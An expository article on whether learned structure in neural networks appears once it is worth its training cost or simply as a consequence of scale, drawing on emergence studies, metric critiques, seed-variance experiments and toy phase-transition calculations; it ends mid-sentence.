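# Does internal structure in neural networks form at a cost threshold or as a by-product of scale?

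## What the two descriptions claim

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a probability for every word that might come next. Engineers start the parameters at random values and then run an automatic procedure, called training, which adjusts them until the outputs fit the data. Researchers who examine the inside of a trained network often find recognisable structure that no engineer designed, such as groups of components that carry out one computation together, parts that specialise, and internal signals that represent things the training data never labelled.

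In one description, a structure forms when training makes it worth its cost, and in the other, it appears on its own once the network is large enough. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words. "Cost", "spontaneous" and "emergence" each have more than one meaning in this literature, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which description is right.

### A small network, step by step

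Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained a network small enough to serve as a worked example. The data are sequences of ten symbols, each A, B or C, generated by a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between three hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. The network receives only the symbols and is trained to give probabilities for the next one. It is a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with four layers and about 142,000 parameters. Transformers alternate attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another, with small sub-networks that process each position separately.

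The loss is the number that training reduces. Here it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next, averaged over many predictions. A probability of 0.9 for the right symbol gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. Because the process is random, even a perfect predictor has some loss. Farrugia-Roberts subtracted that amount and tracked the excess.

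In one training step the program draws 64 fresh sequences, computes the loss on them, works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, and η is the step size, which was 0.01. Farrugia-Roberts repeated the step 10 million times, which took about 3.7 hours, and did this for 16 networks with different random starting points, called seeds.

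Even in a case this small, "scale" can refer to several quantities. Farrugia-Roberts increased the number of training steps, and with it the compute and the number of distinct training sequences, but kept the parameter count fixed. Comparisons between small and large language models usually increase the parameter count, and often the data as well. A claim that a structure comes with scale is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which quantity increased.

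### Structure and capability

A capability is something a model can do, and researchers can measure it from the model's outputs alone. A structure is an identifiable organisation inside the network. To measure one, researchers have to look at the parameters or at the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes.

The capability in the worked example is near-optimal prediction. The structure is a representation of how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far, which a perfect predictor has to track. These three probabilities add up to one, so they mark a point in a triangle. Farrugia-Roberts fitted a linear probe, a simple readout trained afterwards, to recover that point from the network's last layer of activations. The probe's error and the excess loss both fell during training, roughly as power laws.

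The two measurements may eventually stop moving together. In a single run of 100 million steps, the probe's error had begun to rise by about 50 million steps and later seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a network of finite size cannot express the ideal probabilities exactly and may learn a close approximation instead. Structure and performance are correlated, but it is still unclear whether the sharper structure causes the better predictions.

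In larger networks, these structures are often circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on network internals and defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, in which the nodes are components or internal representations and the edges carry information between them. It also collects cases where structure and capability don't change together. The components that run an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm persists. In grokking, a small network memorises its training examples early but gets unseen examples right only much later, and the circuit behind the late success grows gradually in between. A jump in a test score is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside the network, and we can't infer from a flat score that nothing happened.

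### What "training cost" can mean

In the cost account, the cost of a structure is whatever the structure uses up under the training objective and its constraints. "Training cost" also has two common meanings that don't apply here. It can mean loss, because "cost function" is an old synonym for it, so a low training cost may simply mean that the network predicts well. It can also mean compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations and the hours and electricity they require.

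Weight decay makes the price easy to see. It is a penalty on the size of the weights, which engineers commonly apply during training, and in its simplest form the procedure minimises

J(θ) = L(θ) + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of all squared weights and λ sets how heavily they count. Suppose λ is 0.001 and a certain circuit adds 20 to that sum. Its price is 0.02, and the circuit lowers J only if it cuts the average loss by more than 0.02. If it helps on one prediction in a hundred, it has to save more than 2 units of loss on each of those. The same circuit can pay on one body of text and fail to pay on another, in networks of identical size.

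A structure can also take up room that other structures could use. Barez and colleagues describe the superposition hypothesis, which says that networks encode more features (internal representations of concepts) than their layers have dimensions by giving the features directions that are nearly at right angles. If this is right, each extra feature overlaps a little with the rest, and that overlap is one drawback of adding it even when no weight penalty applies.

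A wider network needs more computation per training step, but it also has more room, so forming any one structure may take less away from the rest of the network. The claim "The structure appeared once training cost enough" could therefore be true if "cost" means computation and false if it means what the rest of the network loses to the structure.

### What "spontaneous" can mean

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) distinguishes two senses of "emergent". Many papers on language models use the word for any ability that developers did not explicitly train for, such as analogical or legal reasoning. The natural sciences use it in a stronger sense, for order that comes "for free". A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage under pressure (piezoelectricity) because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms bond, without having been designed, trained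 or selected to do so.

A structure is undesigned if no engineer asked for it, and unfavoured if nothing in training pushed towards it in particular. The triangle of probabilities in Farrugia-Roberts's networks is undesigned, since the training signal concerned only the next symbol. But training did favour it, because the best possible prediction requires those probabilities, so lowering the loss tended to move the network towards them. (Whether anything favoured the linear form in which the network stores them is a separate question.) A structure can therefore be spontaneous in the everyday sense and still be driven by cost. This distinction resolves much of the disagreement between the two descriptions, but not all of it.

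Krakauer and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that trained networks contain much structure that training did not favour. They separate "knowledge-out" systems, where many simple and near-identical parts produce complex order by themselves, from "knowledge-in" systems, which draw their order from a complex environment. Language models are knowledge-in systems, since training adjusts every parameter individually on a vast body of text. The argument has force, but it shows only that training could have favoured any given structure, not that it did so in a particular case.

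*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, a 2026 paper on grammar in cellular automata, uses "emergence" in a further sense, to mean global order that grows out of local rules with no central schedule. This sense concerns how a system runs. It is compatible with either description of training, because a training procedure may still have rewarded the local rules.

### Three accounts

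Under the cost-threshold description, a structure forms when it reduces the training loss by more than the penalty the objective places on it. Size matters only to the extent that it changes the loss reduction or the penalty.

Under the by-product account, a structure appears as parameters, data or compute grow, even though nothing in training favours it in particular. If so, changing the resources it requires or how useful it is, while keeping scale fixed, should make little difference to whether it forms.

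The usual two descriptions leave out a third possibility, the search account. On this account, a structure would be a net benefit from the start, but training takes a long time to find it. A lucky seed or a well-placed hint should then make it form earlier, even if its benefits and drawbacks stay the same.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, report the kind of result that motivates the search account. They used Pythia, a public family of language models with saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated series of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did, and models of the same size learned it at widely different times. They then took the attention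 patterns (which positions each head draws on) from the first checkpoint that could do a task and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it. Imposing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the later checkpoint's performance.

This identifies the missing piece. It does not show that the piece would have been worth forming from the beginning, since the two checkpoints are at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. A synthetic task in the same paper comes closer to showing that. Each output bit depended on three of sixteen input bits, and ordinary training went through long plateaus with sudden drops. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention heads towards the right three bits, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once, on the same data and at the same size. But supplying the pattern also spares the network the weights it would have used to represent it, so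 the nudge may have reduced the number of weights needed as well as the difficulty of the search.

Larger Pythia models acquired the capabilities earlier on average, which is consistent with all three accounts. Greater capacity may have lowered the cost of forming the structure, more attention heads may have meant more chances to find the pattern, or the structure may simply come with size. For the same reason, a smooth curve of structure against scale does little to distinguish them. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) reports that the number of "Rosetta Neurons", single neurons that different networks have in common, grows with scale as a sublinear power law, so doubling the scale less than doubles the count. We would see this growth if the structure were a by-product of scale, but also if its cost fell steadily as networks grew.

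The two accounts can also both be true, since a structure may have to pass a cost threshold and then still take a long time to find. The claim that a structure is worth having from the start needs care when the structure has several parts. The number task required both a head that looks at the previous token (a word or piece of a word) and a head that copies. Training has to reach the finished circuit through unfinished versions, and half of such a circuit may not reduce the loss at all.

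### Emergence and phase transitions

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability of language models as one that smaller models lack, larger models have, and extrapolation from the smaller models would not predict. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as the most used definition in current research. The definition covers only capabilities, not internal structure.

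Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes explicit what any such claim has to specify. There must be a series of models M_s, where s may be size, training time, data diversity or something else, a distribution of test questions, and a scoring rule m. The quantity that emerges, or doesn't, is the average score

A_s = E[m(M_s, x, y)]

over questions x with answers y. Three-digit addition is a typical case: as Krakauer and colleagues recount it, accuracy was 1% for a model of 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Change the scoring rule and the same models may give a gentle slope, since some rules give no credit for near misses. Zhao therefore reserves "mechanistic emergence" for cases where the score depends on an internal mechanism that differs in kind from the one in small models, and asks for interventions as evidence, such as removing the mechanism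 and seeing the ability go.

Krakauer and colleagues set a stricter standard for emergence, which neither surprise nor a sudden jump is enough to meet. They require new coarse-grained variables inside the network, which give a short description that predicts its behaviour and makes the individual weights irrelevant, much as pressure and flow let an engineer ignore single molecules. They list five typical marks of emergence, at least some of which should be present: reorganisation as parts are added, a critical point, compressed internal representations, a new internal "alphabet" for regularities, and transfer to new tasks. A discontinuity is neither necessary nor sufficient. In their example, a program does nothing until its last control loop is in place. Its performance then jumps, but nobody would call the jump emergence. This standard is reasonable, but it concerns what a structure is,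 whereas the cost, by-product and search accounts concern why it formed. A compressed internal model with all five marks could have formed in any of the three ways.

A phase transition is a qualitative change at a critical value of some quantity. It can be a jump, which physicists call first-order, or a continuous onset, in which something rises from zero without a break. Both can follow from a cost threshold. Let m be the strength of a structure, b its benefit and p its price per unit of strength, and let a constant c > 0 stand for diminishing returns. Training then minimises

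F(m) = (p − b)m + (c/2)m², with m ≥ 0.

When b is below p, F is lowest at m = 0. Once b exceeds p, the minimum moves to m = (b − p)/c, which grows steadily from zero, so the structure develops gradually even though the threshold is sharp. If the structure is useless until complete, F has two minima, one without the structure and one with it. As b rises, the minimum with the structure becomes the lower one, and the best solution jumps even though F changes smoothly. Zhao describes grokking in these terms, with a memorising and a generalising minimum. Training may stay in the old minimum long after the new one has become better, in which case an observer could mistake a cost threshold for slow search.

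Researchers often use the term more loosely for neural networks. Barez and colleagues apply it to qualitative shifts in behaviour or internals without assuming that the shifts are discontinuous or simultaneous. The analogy with physics is also imperfect, as Krakauer and colleagues point out, because temperature is one number, whereas the "scale" of a language model combines text and parameters that depend on one another in complicated ways.

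### What depends on the answer

If the cost account is right about a structure, its cost and benefit are the things to measure, and developers can prevent or induce it at a fixed model size by changing the penalty, the architecture or the data. If it is a by-product of scale, they can do little except choose a different scale, and they have to forecast it from a curve over scales. If search is the obstacle, hints can induce the structure, but its absence from one run is weak evidence that it will be absent from the next, which may have a luckier seed. Some interventions do work at a fixed size. Barez and colleagues describe an architectural change that made induction heads (a circuit that continues repeated sequences) form earlier in training, and 6.9-billion-parameter models that failed to acquire hazardous biological knowledge after developers filtered related material out of the training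 text. Forecasting is less advanced. Nearly all the demonstrations Barez and colleagues found of an internal change preceding a change in behaviour came from researchers who already knew how the run had ended.

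## Comparing models of different sizes

Developers usually train language models in families, using the same recipe for each model but varying the number of parameters. Much of the argument about emergence began with plots of test scores across such families. These plots measure capabilities, so they give only indirect evidence about structure, but a jump in score at a certain size is a natural reason to suspect that something new formed inside the network at that size.

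### The 2022 plots

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected jumps in performance that other groups had published and called them emergent abilities. Typically, performance stays near random guessing up to some critical scale and then rises well above chance. They plotted performance against training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the model's input contains a few solved examples and a new question, and its parameters don't change.

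"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" showed eight tasks, across five model families, on which performance stayed near chance until the models reached a certain scale and then rose sharply. On an arithmetic test with two- and three-digit numbers, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The score of Google's LaMDA on the same test rose only at 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better.

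The Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed it at 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same architecture and objective in the relevant respects, later passed at 540 billion. A lack of improvement as models grow is therefore poor evidence that their design can't do a task.

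Some techniques also began to help only at a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the answer beat ordinary prompting only at around 10²³ FLOPs, while training a model to write down intermediate steps in long addition already helped at 40 million parameters. The thresholds in the collection range from 40 million to 540 billion parameters, so any critical scale seems to be specific to a task and technique rather than common to networks in general.

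Even for a single task, the threshold differed between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 tests, LaMDA at 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 175 billion scored near chance, but PaLM scored above chance with 62 billion parameters and less training compute. Wei and colleagues suggested two possible reasons: better data (PaLM's text had more code and more languages) and differences in architecture, such as the way PaLM splits up digits. Nobody had varied these one at a time, because the training runs would have cost too much. The result is harder to explain if structure is a by-product of parameter count alone than if scale also includes data.

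Wei and colleagues offered two tentative reasons why an ability might need a minimum size. A task that takes *l* sequential steps may need a network with a number of layers proportional to *l*, and answering factual questions may need enough parameters to store the facts. In both cases, a network that is too small cannot form the necessary structure at all, so a jump in ability caused by such a limit would be little evidence about whether structure forms when its benefits outweigh its costs.

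### Why the jumps mattered for safety

A few months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the average loss falls along a smooth power law, over several orders of magnitude, when developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Specific abilities, however, can improve abruptly. Besides three-digit addition, they cited DeepMind's Gopher models, which scored under 30% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60% at 280 billion. In a family of Google models that write programs, the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous two orders of magnitude.

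Both patterns can hold at once for the same reason that seasonal averages are easier to predict than tomorrow's weather. The average loss is a weighted sum,

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …

where w₁ is the share of all predictions that belong to task 1 and L₁ is the loss on them. If one prediction in 100,000 belongs to a task, and the loss on that task falls by 2, then L falls by 0.00002. Nobody would notice that on a loss curve, even though the model may have gone from hopeless to competent.

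The combination worried Ganguli and colleagues. Because the loss is predictable, a developer can estimate what a larger model will cost and how much better it will be in general, which makes the investment less risky and speeds up development. But the developer can't predict from this which abilities will appear, and a harmful one might be missing from every smaller model tested. They added that even if all abilities improved smoothly with scale, some may stay unknown until someone happens to try the right input, because people can type anything into these models.

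### The choice of score

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps came largely from how researchers scored the answers. If an answer is ten tokens long and gets credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p, with independent errors, has an expected score of p¹⁰.

| Probability that a token is right | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
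|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

Suppose the rows are three models of increasing size. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but someone who saw only the last column would conclude that the smallest model can't do the task and the largest can.

The same thing happens along a whole scaling curve. Let the loss per token be ℓ(N) = aN^(−α), a power law in the parameter count N with positive constants a and α. The probability of a right token is then e^(−ℓ), and the chance of getting a k-token answer entirely right is

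S(N) = exp(−k a N^(−α)).

The score S is practically zero while kℓ is large, and reaches 0.37 when ℓ falls to 1/k. Solving for the model size N shows that doubling the answer length k multiplies the size needed for a given score by 2^(1/α), or 4 if α is 0.5. The same smooth improvement can therefore give different "critical sizes" for tasks that differ only in answer length.

Small test sets make the problem worse. A model with a true score of 0.001 will probably get nothing right on 100 questions, so a researcher would record the ability as absent even though the model occasionally answers correctly.

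Schaeffer and colleagues first tested this on existing claims. They rescored arithmetic answers, giving credit for partly correct ones, and, as Quanta Magazine described the result, larger models got more and more of the digits right, without a sudden jump. They also found that the abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared mostly under a few all-or-nothing scores, and that claimed jumps disappeared under smoother ones. Then they deliberately produced "emergence" in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score. If an image classifier gets credit only when it labels every image in a group correctly, a steady improvement will look like a sudden one.

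The argument can be tried on the three-digit addition scores, which were about 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If each answer had three digits and the model got each digit right independently, these scores would correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93, a fairly even climb on a logarithmic size axis. Independence is a simplifying assumption, since carrying links the digits, but the calculation makes the jump look much less abrupt.

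Schaeffer went further than the evidence when he told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, "The mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." By his own paper's count, 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the sharpest breakthroughs stayed emergent. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection in 2022. They warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual gains, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss on the right answer improved in small models whose scores were still at chance. But they thought the choice of metric was an incomplete explanation at best, because scores also jump on many classification tasks, where the model picks an option and there is no partial credit.

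Choosing an option involves a threshold, because a small rise in the right option's probability can change the answer from wrong to right if it makes that option the most probable one. For the score on a whole test to jump, many questions would have to cross this threshold at about the same model size, and the scoring rule doesn't explain why they would.

An ability can improve sharply with model size under one score and smoothly under another. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether such an ability should still count as emergent, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The all-or-nothing score matters to someone who needs a correct sum, but neither score settles much about how structure forms. A single circuit that strengthens gradually can make an exact-match score rise sharply, and the loss can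 fall smoothly even if dozens of circuits each form abruptly, as long as they form at different sizes. The critique undermines most of the jumps as evidence that structure has a threshold, but it doesn't show that there are no thresholds.

### Thresholds in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by plotting task scores against training loss instead of model size or compute. Models with the same training corpus, tokenization (the way of cutting text into tokens) and architecture got the same scores on various tasks when their loss was the same, even if they differed in size and amount of training data. On some tasks, scores began to rise only once the loss fell below a specific value, even with continuous scoring. Du and colleagues therefore proposed defining emergent abilities as those that appear in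 models with lower loss and could not be predicted from the trend among models with higher loss.

Wei and colleagues had drawn a plot of this kind for Gopher and another DeepMind model, Chinchilla, but it looked much like the others because loss and compute were so closely correlated in these models. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used similar compute. Since training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, Chinchilla must have seen around four times as much text. Both families rose clearly above chance on MMLU by about 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, Gopher with 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla with 70 billion. More text apparently made up for fewer parameters. Du and colleagues found this more generally, which makes it hard to argue that parameter count in itself produces abilities.

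Du and colleagues' threshold is a level of loss, the average error over the whole body of text. The threshold in the cost account applies to a single structure, which can cross it at any level of loss. If structures formed much more easily in larger networks because those networks have more room, we would expect large models to acquire an ability at a higher loss than small ones. Du and colleagues found the same performance at the same loss, which is mild evidence against a strong effect of size on how easily structures form.

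Similar abilities at equal loss across model sizes are only mild evidence that loss determines when structure forms, because loss is partly an effect of structure. Suppose training tends to add structures in about the same order, the most useful ones first. Two models with equal loss would then contain roughly the same structures and have similar abilities. Loss would predict ability well even if it had not caused any of the structures to form.

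### Different seeds, different curves

Most scaling plots have one model per size, so a jump between two neighbouring points could come from the change in size or from chance variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition with 200 random seeds at each size. The training examples went up to length 35, and the test examples were length 40. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

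When some training runs succeed and others fail, a gradual change can look sudden. Let q be the share of runs that succeed, and suppose that successful runs score 0.9 and failed ones 0. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between two sizes, the average score rises from 0.36 to 0.54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 0.9. A researcher who trains one model at each size may well see that jump. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that the most common score of their addition models jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs above 20% accuracy and the average score of those runs mostly rose gradually. On a companion counting task, one seed produced a sudden, large improvement as the models grew and another produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

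The only abrupt change was the appearance of a group of successful runs, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues increased depth and at two attention heads per layer when they increased width. One-layer models never solved the longer sums, however wide they were, even though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. There seems to be a minimum capacity, but it was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a plot with one run per size would have put the threshold too high.

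Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced exact match with the loss on each answer's worst token, averaged over all the questions. This measure is continuous if the loss on each token is, and the two groups still appeared when they used it.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch is too expensive, so for a more realistic test they used the public Qwen2.5 language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, 80 times for each setting, and then trained the whole network further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of around 25%, while a score of zero means that the model didn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer. With 5% MMLU questions in the training data, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. With 10%, some stayed near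 zero and others scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, they all scored at least around 25%. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all reached this level with only 10% MMLU questions. The loss on the MMLU answers also split into groups, but the training loss of the same kind of runs formed one smooth hump, so the training loss alone would not have revealed the split.

This is weaker evidence about pretraining than you would expect from 80 runs, because all of them started with the same trained lower layers and much of what the successful ones learned was the answer format. The addition experiment is less confounded, but its networks are tiny.

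In their grammar experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct English rule, which is based on sentence structure, and a shortcut based on word order. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the correct rule, three-layer models scored about 70% on questions that tell the two rules apart, with no split between seeds. Among six-layer models, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, but chance still determined which one.

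When two runs have the same size and the same data and only one succeeds, luck clearly matters, which fits the search account. But for the language-model experiment, Zhao and colleagues also suggest that abilities compete for limited capacity in small models, and that the starting point and the order of the data influence which ones develop. That is closer to the cost account, since the capacity a structure takes from others is part of its cost. Either way, the results count against a strict by-product account, on which a structure reliably appears at a fixed size.

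### Forecasting a score

If abilities improved smoothly under the right score, it should be possible to forecast them. Forecasting loss is the easier part. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, describe the usual method, which fits a curve to a series of small training runs and extends it:

L(C) = L∞ + A C^(−α)

where C is compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α come from the fit. They recommend holding back some of the sizes and repeating runs with different seeds, to see whether the curve predicts results that didn't go into it. The uncertainty grows with the distance of the extrapolation, and a change in the data or the training procedure can change the curve itself.

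Even a good loss forecast may predict a score only roughly. In the ten-token example, the score is e^(−10ℓ), so if the forecast of per-token loss is off by 0.05, the predicted score is off by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the predicted score is 0.40, the actual score could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.66. This is one way an ability that improves smoothly in principle can still surprise its developers. Where runs split into two groups, the forecast also has to include the chance that a run succeeds, and one run per size gives very little information about that chance.

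Zhao and colleagues cite 2024 work in which Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on tasks that had seemed to need a larger scale, and some of the abilities then appeared in smaller models. Those models may therefore have had enough capacity and lacked only enough relevant examples in their training text. If so, the original size curve showed how much ordinary training a model of each size needed to pick up a rare skill, and the threshold did not mark the smallest network that could hold the structure.

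### Internal connectivity across sizes

All these studies measure outputs. Xiao, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models*, instead studied the weights of Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. They treated each neuron as a point in a network and each weight w as a link of length 1/|w|, so stronger connections are shorter. The distance between two neurons is the length of the shortest path between them, plus a term that grows with the number of links.

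From each neuron they then drew a growing circle of radius r and counted how many neurons it covered. The count grows roughly as r^D, where the exponent D describes how connections spread out around that neuron. From the way these counts vary over the whole network they computed a spectrum of exponents, and took two numbers from it. The first, α₀, is the most common exponent, which they use as a measure of irregularity. The second, w, is the width of the spectrum, a measure of how much the patterns of connection differ. They combined the two into a "degree of emergence" at training time t:

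E = (w(t)/w(0)) · log(α₀(0)/α₀(t))

E is positive if the network has become more regular than it was at the start. With natural logarithms, a network whose spectrum has doubled in width and whose α₀ has dropped by 10% has an E of about 0.21.

The spectrum widened in both small and large models, but the change in regularity depended on model size. In models above 100 million parameters, regularity increased until about step 35,000 and then levelled off. It rose slightly in the 31-million-parameter model but didn't keep rising, and it fell somewhat in the 14-million-parameter model. Late in training, E increased with the logarithm of model size. Within individual models, E rose and levelled off together with scores on LAMBADA, which tests understanding of a passage's context, and PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning.

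This is a real difference in internal organisation between small and large models, which no test score could show. Its connection with emergence is looser than the metric's name implies. Xiao and colleagues didn't compute E for the two smallest models because they tie emergence to self-organisation, which those models hadn't shown. The 14-million-parameter model's E would have been negative under the formula. The plot of E against size therefore starts above the range where the change seems to occur, so it can't show whether the onset is sharp. The correlation with test scores is also weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise quickly early in training and then flatten will correlate. Xiao and colleagues averaged over ten random samples of neurons, which shows that the measurement is stable but not how much the result would change with another seed.

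Xiao and colleagues say these connection patterns develop spontaneously. Their measurements show that nobody designed the patterns, but not whether training favoured them. The larger models might have had more room for regular connections, or they might have been further along in learning than the small ones at the same training step.

### What changes along with size

Larger models differ from smaller ones in much more than parameter count. In the model families that Wei and colleagues examined, many developers trained all sizes on the same number of examples. A model with ten times the parameters then uses about ten times the compute and normally ends with a lower loss. Other developers increase the data along with the parameters, so compute grows even faster. Wei and colleagues concluded that emergence is probably best seen as a function of many correlated variables. The problem is just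 as serious for internal structures as for benchmark scores. For example, outlier features, a small set of internal dimensions with extreme values, first drew attention in large models, but that doesn't show that parameter count alone produces them.

If a circuit is missing at 1 billion parameters and present at 10 billion, even in models that saw the same text, the difference could still be due to more room, more chances to find the pattern, or size itself, as with the Pythia results. A finer score would show more clearly where the change begins, and more seeds would show how much luck is involved, but neither would distinguish between these three explanations.

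## Theory in which structure forms when it is worth its cost

A plot across model sizes shows where a structure appears, but not whether its benefit began to exceed its cost there. In very small models, theorists can write down both quantities and calculate where the benefit exceeds the cost. Such thresholds exist, and some produce jumps. But the same calculations imply that a structure governed only by cost will often appear at a particular scale, so the cost account is harder to distinguish from the by-product account than it sounds.

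### A chain of single weights

Take a network with one input, one output and a chain of k single weights between them. Each weight multiplies the signal it receives, so the whole network multiplies its input by the product m = w₁w₂…w_k. Suppose the right multiplier is s. Write γ for the strength of weight decay, so that training minimises

J = ½(s − m)² + (γ/2)(w₁² + … + w_k²).

The structure here is the working connection from input to output, and m is its strength. If any weight in the chain is zero, m is zero and the network outputs nothing.

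Many sets of weights give the same m, and the cheapest has weights of equal size, each m^(1/k). The price of a connection of strength m is therefore (kγ/2)m^(2/k), and the best solution minimises

F(m) = ½(s − m)² + (kγ/2)m^(2/k), with m ≥ 0.

With a single weight, the best m is s/(1 + γ). Weight decay shrinks the connection but never removes it, so there is no threshold.

With two weights, the price is γm, a constant γ per unit of strength. The first unit of strength reduces the error term at a rate of s, so the connection is worth having only if s exceeds γ, and the best strength is

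m = max(0, s − γ).

If s is 1 and γ falls slowly from 2, the connection in the best network stays at zero until γ reaches 1, then grows steadily. This is the continuous onset described earlier, with s as the benefit and γ as the cost.

Three weights behave differently because a weak connection has little strength relative to its penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Three weights of 0.1 have squares that add up to 0.03, and their product, which is the connection's strength, is only 0.001. With three weights of 0.8, the penalty is 64 times as large, but the connection is 512 times as strong. A small version of the structure adds more penalty than benefit, even when the full version would be worthwhile.

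To find the threshold, look for a strength m > 0 at which F is level and has the same value as at m = 0. The two conditions are

s − m = γm^(−1/3) and sm − m²/2 = (3γ/2)m^(2/3).

Multiplying the left-hand condition by m gives γm^(2/3) = (s − m)m. Substituting this into the other condition and dividing by m gives s − m/2 = (3/2)(s − m), so m = s/2 and γ = (s/2)^(4/3). For s = 1, the best strength jumps from 0 to 0.5 as γ falls past about 0.397, so no value of γ makes a strength of 0.2 the best choice.

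The jump is larger for longer chains. With four weights and s = 1, the same derivation gives a jump from 0 to two-thirds at γ ≈ 0.272.

### From the chain to whole networks

The pattern carries over to networks with many weights in each layer. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, analysed deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, with some random noise on the hidden neurons. They proved that as weight decay varies, a network with no hidden layer (ordinary linear regression) has no transition, a network with one hidden layer (corresponding to the two-weight chain) has a continuous transition, and a network with two or more hidden layers has a discontinuous one.

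For one hidden layer, the onset comes exactly at

γ = ‖E[xy]‖.

The right-hand side is the length of the vector obtained by multiplying each input by its correct output and averaging over the data. It measures how strongly the inputs predict the output. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so in this case a bigger network doesn't make the structure more worthwhile. In deeper networks, size has some influence on the critical point, but weight decay has more. When Ziyin and Ueda trained such networks, the onset came at about 0.45 with one hidden layer, close to the predicted value, and the jump came at about 0.15 with two.

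They also proved that, in networks of finite depth, the lowest achievable value of the objective does not jump even where the best solution does. This result also covers nonlinear networks, so a smooth curve of the best achievable loss is not evidence against a sudden change of structure.

If the weight penalty causes the threshold, a different kind of penalty should remove it. Ziyin and Ueda replaced the squared penalty with one that rises as a higher power of weight size, which barely penalizes small weights. Setting all weights to zero was then no longer the best solution, even when the penalty was very strong.

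Linear networks are very different from language models. Ziyin and Ueda also tested networks with tanh neurons, which respond almost linearly to weak inputs, and found the same two kinds of transition. They warn that the theory may not apply to ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, because the theory requires smoothness at zero and ReLU has a kink there.

A network with a single output either learns something or learns nothing, which is a thin notion of structure. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, extended the analysis to many outputs. The data then contain several features, each a direction in the inputs that predicts a direction in the outputs, with a strength η. Every feature has its own transition, and the strongest features come first as weight decay falls. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each feature behaves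 like a separate chain with s = η. The formulas above then give these thresholds for three strengths that Ladewig and colleagues use as an example:

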